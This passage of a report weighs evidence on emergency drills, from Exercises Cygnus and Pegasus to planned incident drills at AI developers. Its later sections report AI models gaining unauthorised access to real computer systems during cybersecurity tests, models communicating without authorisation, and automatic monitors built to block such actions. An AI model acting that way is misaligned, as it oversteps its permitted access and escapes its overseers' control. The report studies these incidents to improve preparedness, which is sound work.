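A written procedure has a clear advantage over a conversation because people who missed the conversation can still use it. But it isn't clear that agencies should write everything down. Some officials preferred to let crews adapt, and one recalled that when a natural disaster knocked out nearly all communications, responders went out, found people and rescued them. The sample is tiny, and the officials were describing what they thought their agencies would do.

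### What these cases cannot show

We know about Pam and Cygnus in such detail because a disaster followed each one and investigators looked for missed warnings. Suppose agencies typically complete about a third of the lessons from any exercise. Only the exercises that precede a disaster get a public inquiry, and each inquiry would find two-thirds of the lessons undone and treat this as a scandal. So we can't tell from these cases whether completing eight lessons out of 22 is unusually poor or ordinary.

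Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the lesson that mattered. In 2017, British officials had to choose between preparing for flu, a coronavirus, floods, terrorism and many other threats, and mass testing capacity might have gone unused for 30 years. The Inquiry makes a good argument that this capacity would have been worth the cost, but it did so after the pandemic.

It is also impossible to observe how agencies would have responded to Katrina without the Pam exercise, or to Covid-19 without Cygnus. Lessons that agencies did carry out may have prevented harm that investigators never saw, another case of hidden feedback. Success stories are biased the other way, toward making drills look effective. Journalists wrote about Morgan Stanley because nearly everyone survived, and a firm that drilled just as hard on the 90th floor would not have become an example.

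Researchers could avoid much of this by starting from exercises instead of disasters. They could take every major exercise held in a given year, whether or not a disaster followed, and check two years later which of the recorded actions were finished. This would show how often organisations act on what they record, though not how many lives that saves. Governments would have to publish their lists of actions.

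### Exercise Pegasus

The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise, and an action plan naming who will do what within six months. Britain's first big test of this recommendation was Exercise Pegasus, a pandemic exercise held in autumn 2025.

Pegasus corrected some of the faults of Cygnus. Participants faced a new enterovirus from a fictional island and worked through its emergence, containment and mitigation on three separate days, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. They therefore practised the early stage that Cygnus had skipped. A minister told the House of Lords that about 6,000 professionals took part in each phase (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the same debate, Baroness Finn objected that days with breaks between them could not reproduce the exhaustion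 of a real pandemic. Lord Scriven said that local emergency planners now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained.

The follow-up has been slower than the Inquiry wanted. Live participation ended on 5 November 2025, so the three-month deadline for a report fell in early February 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Infectious Diseases* (2025) records a health minister's answer to a question about that deadline and an action plan. The minister committed to neither, but promised a report "in due course" that would also cover a fourth phase, on recovery, planned for 2026. The government could argue that the three months start only after that phase, but ministers had scheduled it for the summer, so even then a winter report would probably be late.

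Some early findings did feed into the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published in March, which sets out improvements up to 2030. The government says the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. In the summer of 2026, the Cabinet Office was still aiming to deliver the full report that winter, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). As of early December 2026, the report does not appear to be out, and there is no public list of the lessons from Pegasus to check progress against.

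## Whether the findings apply to drills for AI incidents

How AI developers prepare for an AI incident is much harder to check than whether the British government has published its report on Exercise Pegasus. An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. The public record consists mainly of accounts of a few government exercises and promises in company policies, and some of those promises are missing from later versions of the policies.

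### What developers have promised

OpenAI made the most specific promise. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first policy on catastrophic risks, gave the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, the job of calling for "safety drills at a recommended minimum yearly basis". OpenAI hoped drills would build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and show how staff might respond under "the pressures of our business or our culture". The group's members were to rotate every year, so a member who was not reappointed might have taken part in only one drill.

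Sixteen months later, the change log in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) included the entry "Deprioritize safety drills" and gave the reason as a shift to "a more durable approach" of continual red-teaming, in which the company attacks and assesses its own safeguards. This reasoning has some merit, since a safeguard that works doesn't need a refresher every three months. But red-teaming mainly tests whether a safeguard holds, while a drill tests what people do when it fails. The two can overlap, since OpenAI's examples of good evidence for a safeguard include studies in which people understand an alert and act on it before serious harm occurs.

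In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. It describes a plan for detecting, investigating and reporting AI safety incidents, after which staff "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". That would be an after-action review, but the document doesn't mention drills. OpenAI's announcement (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so the 2025 decision about drills presumably still stood.

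Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar promise in October 2024. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* named three emergencies: having to pause training because a model had become too capable, a security breach involving a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a severe flaw in a model already in use. It added, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, has no such sentence. Anthropic probably dropped the sentence when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but the change log doesn't mention the removal.

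None of this shows that either company stopped holding drills. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with California law covers how it responds to safety incidents, and companies may well rehearse things they don't write about. But outsiders can check whether a company keeps a public promise, and these two policies now contain less for them to check.

The EU has not filled the gap. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits them to track, document and report serious incidents and to put enough resources into doing so. They must send a first report within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. The shorter deadlines leave little time to work out who should do what, so signatories have a reason to practise. But the commitment on serious incidents leaves companies to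 decide whether to rehearse.

### Exercises that have taken place

Governments have been more open about their exercises. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran two tabletop exercises in 2024 on security incidents involving AI. The second tested a draft playbook for sharing information during such an incident, and CISA published the finished version in January 2025. Testing the draft let participants look for faults before anyone relied on the playbook, a chance the planners of Hurricane Pam never had with their plan.

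Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that the research organisation RAND helped to develop. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second of two turns, an equally capable model with few safety constraints appeared, and anyone could download it. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer, but this was little use against the new model.

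The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis instead of responding to them. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Their priorities afterwards included agreeing in advance what counts as a crisis and giving governments the technical staff to evaluate models independently. Agreeing on a definition costs little, but technical staff need a budget, and lessons that needed funding often went unfinished after Cygnus.

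RAND has also repeated scenarios in the United States. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. An earlier *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario. The ten virus exercises had 119 participants, or about 12 each, so most people probably played only once. Repeating a scenario with new people can teach the organisers a good deal, but it doesn't give the participants repeated practice.

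No one appears to have published a test of how participants in these exercises performed later. The best evidence on whether AI drills work therefore comes from other fields, and some of it applies to AI incidents much better than the rest.

### Experts working in teams

Most participants in the choice experiments and disaster games were students or members of the public. AI incident responders will mostly be specialists, but their expertise probably won't protect them from the main mistakes. Working 747 pilots struggled with emergencies that differed from their training script, and risk professionals took fewer precautions after near misses, much as the public did. We can be fairly confident that both problems apply to AI teams, because neither seems to come from a lack of technical knowledge.

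The large early gains from repetition probably apply less well to AI incident drills. Nursing students improved greatly after one CPR session, but they started with little skill. Engineers who deal with computer failures every week already know how to read logs and wake up a colleague. OpenAI requires security staff to be on call around the clock for its more capable models, and they get regular practice from ordinary alerts. But they rarely halt an expensive training run, cut off paying customers or report their own company to a regulator. Staff would probably learn most from drilling decisions like these, two of which were on Anthropic's 2024 list.

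Such decisions also pass through several people. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes a recommendation, company leaders decide, and the board can reverse the decision. Experiments on individuals reveal little about a chain like that, so the evidence on teams is more useful. After-action reviews helped teams about as much as individuals. In Shirado's evacuation game, groups learned less when the person with reliable information kept changing. An AI company that is hiring quickly is likely to have the same problem. Running some drills without a key person would help staff learn which role to contact.

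Executives should take part too. If only engineers attend, a drill may teach them when to recommend a pause without making anyone more willing to approve one. The asteroid exercise had this weakness, because participants favoured a mission but expected Congress not to fund it.

### Odds that nobody knows

The researchers in most of the earlier experiments knew the odds, but nobody can give an AI team a comparable figure. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is a useful warning that the risk is changing, but a drill organiser can't convert it into an annual rate.

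The base rate a team estimates also depends heavily on what counts as a disaster. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 2026 document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

Even a good estimate of the risk per use would not give a risk per year. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to a letter to the company from Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress. At that rate, about one incident per 47,000 runs, a company would have a 2% chance of an incident in 1,000 runs and an 88% chance in 100,000. This calculation assumes that runs are independent, but a single faulty test environment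 can affect many runs at once. Casar complained that Anthropic had not said what period the runs covered. Even so, a company can greatly increase its annual risk simply by using its models more.

Years without an incident are especially misleading when the risk is rising, because a team that judges by its own record will feel safer as the danger grows. Suppose a company's annual risk starts at 2% and doubles every year. Its chance of at least one incident in five years is 51%, compared with about 10% if the risk stays at 2%. But it still has a 73% chance of getting through the first four years without an incident, and its risk in the fifth year is 32%.

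Drills almost certainly can't teach an AI team the base rate of incidents. Organisers also can't follow the advice to state the true odds, because nobody knows them. Based on Benoît and Dubra's argument, they could instead give a range and explain how little evidence supports it.

### Failures that nobody has seen before

Each generation of AI models can do things that earlier ones could not, so it can fail in new ways, whereas floods behave much as they did a century ago. Varied practice helped the Dutch pilots land with a combination of faults they had not practised, but it gave no clear advantage when the problem was unrelated to their training. AI drills probably have the same limit, and they may reach it sooner because scenario writers have to guess at failures that have never happened.

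Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard this is. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security programme that the company began in early April, before it knew about any of the three incidents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It was also extending its monitoring of the AI agents that its staff use. But in that work the company overlooked tests of its models, especially those run by outside companies, and all three incidents happened in an outside company's test environment. If the same people had written a drill that spring, they would probably have overlooked these tests too.

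General preparations are more likely to help with a surprise. The extra staff and medicines Britain acquired for a no-deal Brexit were useful when Covid-19 arrived. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be searchable logs, a reliable way to reach a decision-maker at night, and an agreement with outside testers about who can stop a test. Drills are a good way to find out whether these work. However, the evidence that general preparation helps in unforeseen disasters is limited.

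### Incidents that are very fast or very slow

Some AI incidents will move too fast for people to stop. After its incidents, Anthropic built an automatic monitor that blocks certain suspicious actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Findings about how quickly nurses start chest compressions have little bearing on this automatic response, which needs to be tested as software. They are more relevant to the next few hours, when people must decide what else to shut down. Accuracy at physical tasks fades faster than speed, but it is uncertain whether the same is true of decisions about AI systems.

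Other incidents will be slow. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents, in April, went undetected for about three months, as Casar notes. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

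A drill that begins with someone declaring an emergency would not have prepared a team for either problem. Exercise Cygnus had the same fault, since it skipped the start of the pandemic. This lesson almost certainly applies to AI, so some drills should begin while everything still looks normal, with the problem visible only to someone who checks.

### Warning signs that might mean nothing

Players in the hurricane and earthquake games always knew when a disaster had struck, but the first sign of an AI incident may be an odd log entry. According to Casar, OpenAI has acknowledged that in late May 2026 one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation, but that nobody escalated this as significant. Anthropic found a similar problem in its checks on training tasks, where reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct automatic warning as a false alarm.

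Reviewers may learn to dismiss warnings because most warnings are false. Suppose one run in 10,000 has a serious problem, and an automatic monitor flags 90% of those runs and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 90 serious problems and about 10,000 harmless runs, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be serious. A reviewer who judged the next flag by the last 20 would have about an 84% chance of having seen no serious problems among them.

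People made the same mistake in the experiments on rare losses, and AI teams are probably very prone to it. More experience with real flags won't necessarily correct it. Organisers could mix staged problems into the reviewers' normal work. In this example, adding 100 staged problems that the monitor flagged would roughly double the share of flags worth escalating. Reviewers might then raise too many false alarms, so organisers would need to count those as well as the problems caught.

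It is harder to say how well such practice would work. The Dutch trial with pilots is the closest evidence, but those pilots knew that something was going to fail and only had to work out what. An AI team often has to decide whether anything has failed. Agreed thresholds for raising the alarm, like those the European officials wanted, would make that decision easier, and drills could show whether staff follow them.

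### Learning from small incidents

AI teams have an advantage over asteroid planners because they have small incidents to learn from, and computers can keep a detailed record of each one. By the end of August 2026, a month after disclosing its three incidents, Anthropic had paused and restarted its outside cybersecurity tests, introduced the new monitor, and asked every organisation running such tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow stricter practices. By comparison, most of the lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete more than three years after the exercise.

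The comparison makes real incidents look somewhat more effective at prompting change than they are. Anthropic was describing its own work, and a company can change its software more easily than a government can expand its hospitals. Some of the work had also begun before the company knew about the incidents. Still, the case fits evidence from rocket launches, where organisations improved more after failures than after successes.

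Companies can also learn from each other's incidents. Casar points out that Anthropic began checking its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Ordinary people's reactions to disasters elsewhere were mixed, but a public report with enough detail for another company to search its own records could be as useful as a drill and would reach many more teams.

However, small incidents are not a reliable guide to large ones. Airlines seemed to learn only from near misses of kinds that had already caused accidents. A quiet period is also weak evidence of safety. If nobody used the eleven months without filters to cause harm, the company would have seen much the same thing as if the filters had been working. We can be fairly confident that small incidents help a company prevent similar ones, but much less confident that they prepare it for a catastrophe.

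### An illustrative AI team

Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year, and its response team holds a drill every quarter. Over five years, the team would hold 20 drills and have about a 10% chance of facing a serious incident (1 − 0.98⁵). If 25% of staff leave each year, 56% of those who took part in the first drill would still be there after two years (0.75²) and 24% after five.

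The team would learn almost nothing from those five years about how likely an incident is. If it had no incidents, it could be 95% confident only that the annual risk was below about 45%. Anyone who counted drills as real incidents would expect four a year, 200 times the true rate.

The table compares this schedule with less frequent ones. As before, it assumes that the gain from a drill fades at a constant rate over 13 months and that the next drill fully restores it. It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave and that replacements have no training until the next drill.

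| Schedule | Drills in five years | Staff who have never drilled, on an average day | Share of the training gain the team has, on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 5 | 13% | 49% |
| Every six months | 10 | 7% | 72% |
| Every three months | 20 | 3.5% | 85% |

Staff turnover matters less here than skill decay. With yearly drills, only 13% of the team has never taken part, but the team gets less than half the possible gain because everyone else is out of practice. Training newcomers as soon as they arrive would therefore solve only the smaller problem. If decision-making skill fades faster than physical skill, yearly drills would help even less.

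### The case for frequent drills

Frequent drills are cheap compared with the harm they might prevent. At four drills a year and a 2% annual risk, the team would hold an average of 200 drills for each real incident. If 15 people each spend half a day on a drill and each person's time costs $3,000 a day, 200 drills cost $4.5 million. If an incident would cause $1 billion in damage, the drills would pay for themselves by preventing 0.45% of it. Even if preparation and disruption made the drills ten times as expensive, they would need to prevent only 4.5% of the damage.

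This argument holds even if the exact odds are unknown, the effect is small, and drills are useless against most new kinds of failure, as long as they help with some. Staff also have few other ways to practise decisions such as pausing a training run, since most will never have to make one for real.

Even with better safeguards, drills are still useful because people have to notice when a safeguard is off, and a leading developer can afford both. Defenders of OpenAI's 2025 decision could argue that the money would do more good if spent on safeguards, and that may be true of the first million dollars.

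A company might still hold too few drills, because most of the damage from a serious incident could fall on other people. If a company expected to bear only 1% of a $1 billion loss, the drills would have to prevent 45% of the damage to be worth their cost to the company. This is a good argument for regulators to require drills, or at least to make companies disclose how often they hold them.

### The case that drills breed false confidence

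The cost calculation assumes that drills do no harm, but they may make people overconfident. A company that has handled 20 staged incidents well may conclude that it can handle a real one, even though its own staff chose the incidents. The Indonesian students became more confident about escaping through a blocked exit, though they don't seem to have practised this. A follow-up to Cygnus reassured Matt Hancock but soon stalled.

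Overconfidence matters most if it changes what the company does. Suppose drills reduce the damage from an incident by 30%, but also make executives willing to release models with fewer precautions. If this raised the annual risk of an incident from 2% to 2.9%, it would cancel the benefit. Nobody would notice such a small change from incident records, because researchers would need about 5,000 company-years of data from companies that run drills, and as many from companies that don't, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

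This problem may be worse in AI than in medicine. The way a baby's shoulder gets stuck doesn't change from year to year, so midwives can practise for the same emergency they would face at a birth. An AI team that excels at last year's scenarios may be rehearsing failures that the company has already fixed. The company might also use its record of drills to persuade regulators that it needs less supervision.

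There is good evidence that people can become more confident than their skills justify, especially after scripted practice, but no study described in this report shows that drills lead organisations to take more risk. Such an effect is plausible because near misses make people choose riskier options. However, a near miss comes with no facilitator to point out what went wrong. A drill that the team fails, followed by an honest review, might well make executives more careful.

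### If AI agents help run the response

AI agents may do part of the work in an incident, such as sorting alerts or suggesting which systems to shut down. In Horowitz and Plonsky's test of repeated choices, two small language models reacted sharply but briefly to a loss. An agent that reacts this way might be too cautious just after a staged incident and learn nothing lasting from it. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so companies would need to repeat the test on the agents they use.

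AI agents could practise on thousands of varied incidents at little cost, and lessons written into their instructions would not fade as a person's memory does. But switching to a new model is a little like replacing the whole team at once, so a company should repeat the drills whenever it switches.

Agents may also confuse drills with real incidents. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic says that when the models met evidence that they were on the real internet, they may have interpreted it to fit what they already believed. An agent that has handled hundreds of staged incidents might treat a real one as another exercise, so it would be safer to have a person confirm whether an incident is real or a drill.

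### A study that could decide between them

Real incidents are too rare to show whether drills help. If drills cut the share of incidents that go badly from 50% to 25%, researchers would need about 55 incidents from teams that had drilled and 55 from teams that hadn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each team had a 2% chance of an incident per year, collecting those 110 incidents would take about 5,500 team-years of records. A study would therefore have to use staged incidents that are as realistic as possible.

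Researchers could randomly assign response teams to one of three schedules for a year:

- one tabletop exercise;
- a drill every quarter that follows much the same script;
- a drill every quarter with a different and unannounced problem, followed by a review and a second attempt.

Six months after the last drill, every team would face several unannounced tests during normal work. Some would be unfamiliar incidents that start with ambiguous signs, and others would be false alarms. A few people outside the team would know about the tests and could stop them if a real problem arose. Graders who did not know a team's drill schedule would score how long it took to recognise the problem, whether it told the right people, what it decided, and how often it overreacted.

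Each team would predict its own score beforehand, and the gap between the prediction and the result would measure false confidence. The researchers would also ask the executives responsible for each team whether they would release a fictional model with a stated level of risk, and how much they would spend on safeguards. Their answers would show whether drills make a company more willing to take risks, which is the main uncertainty in the case against drills.

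If teams with quarterly drills did better in the tests and predicted their scores accurately, that would support frequent drills. If they predicted much higher scores than they earned, and their executives approved riskier releases, the critics would be right. If only the quarterly group with scripted drills became overconfident, the remedy would be to change the drills and keep the schedule.

The study would need about 35 teams in each group, or 105 in total, to detect an effect as large as the average benefit of after-action reviews. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, a little over half as large, would take nearly 300. The leading AI developers don't have that many response teams, so most would have to come from banks, hospitals, software companies and government agencies that use AI. The researchers could then run the same tests with the few teams at leading developers to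 see whether the results look similar. Developers would have to agree in advance to let the researchers publish the scores, including poor ones.
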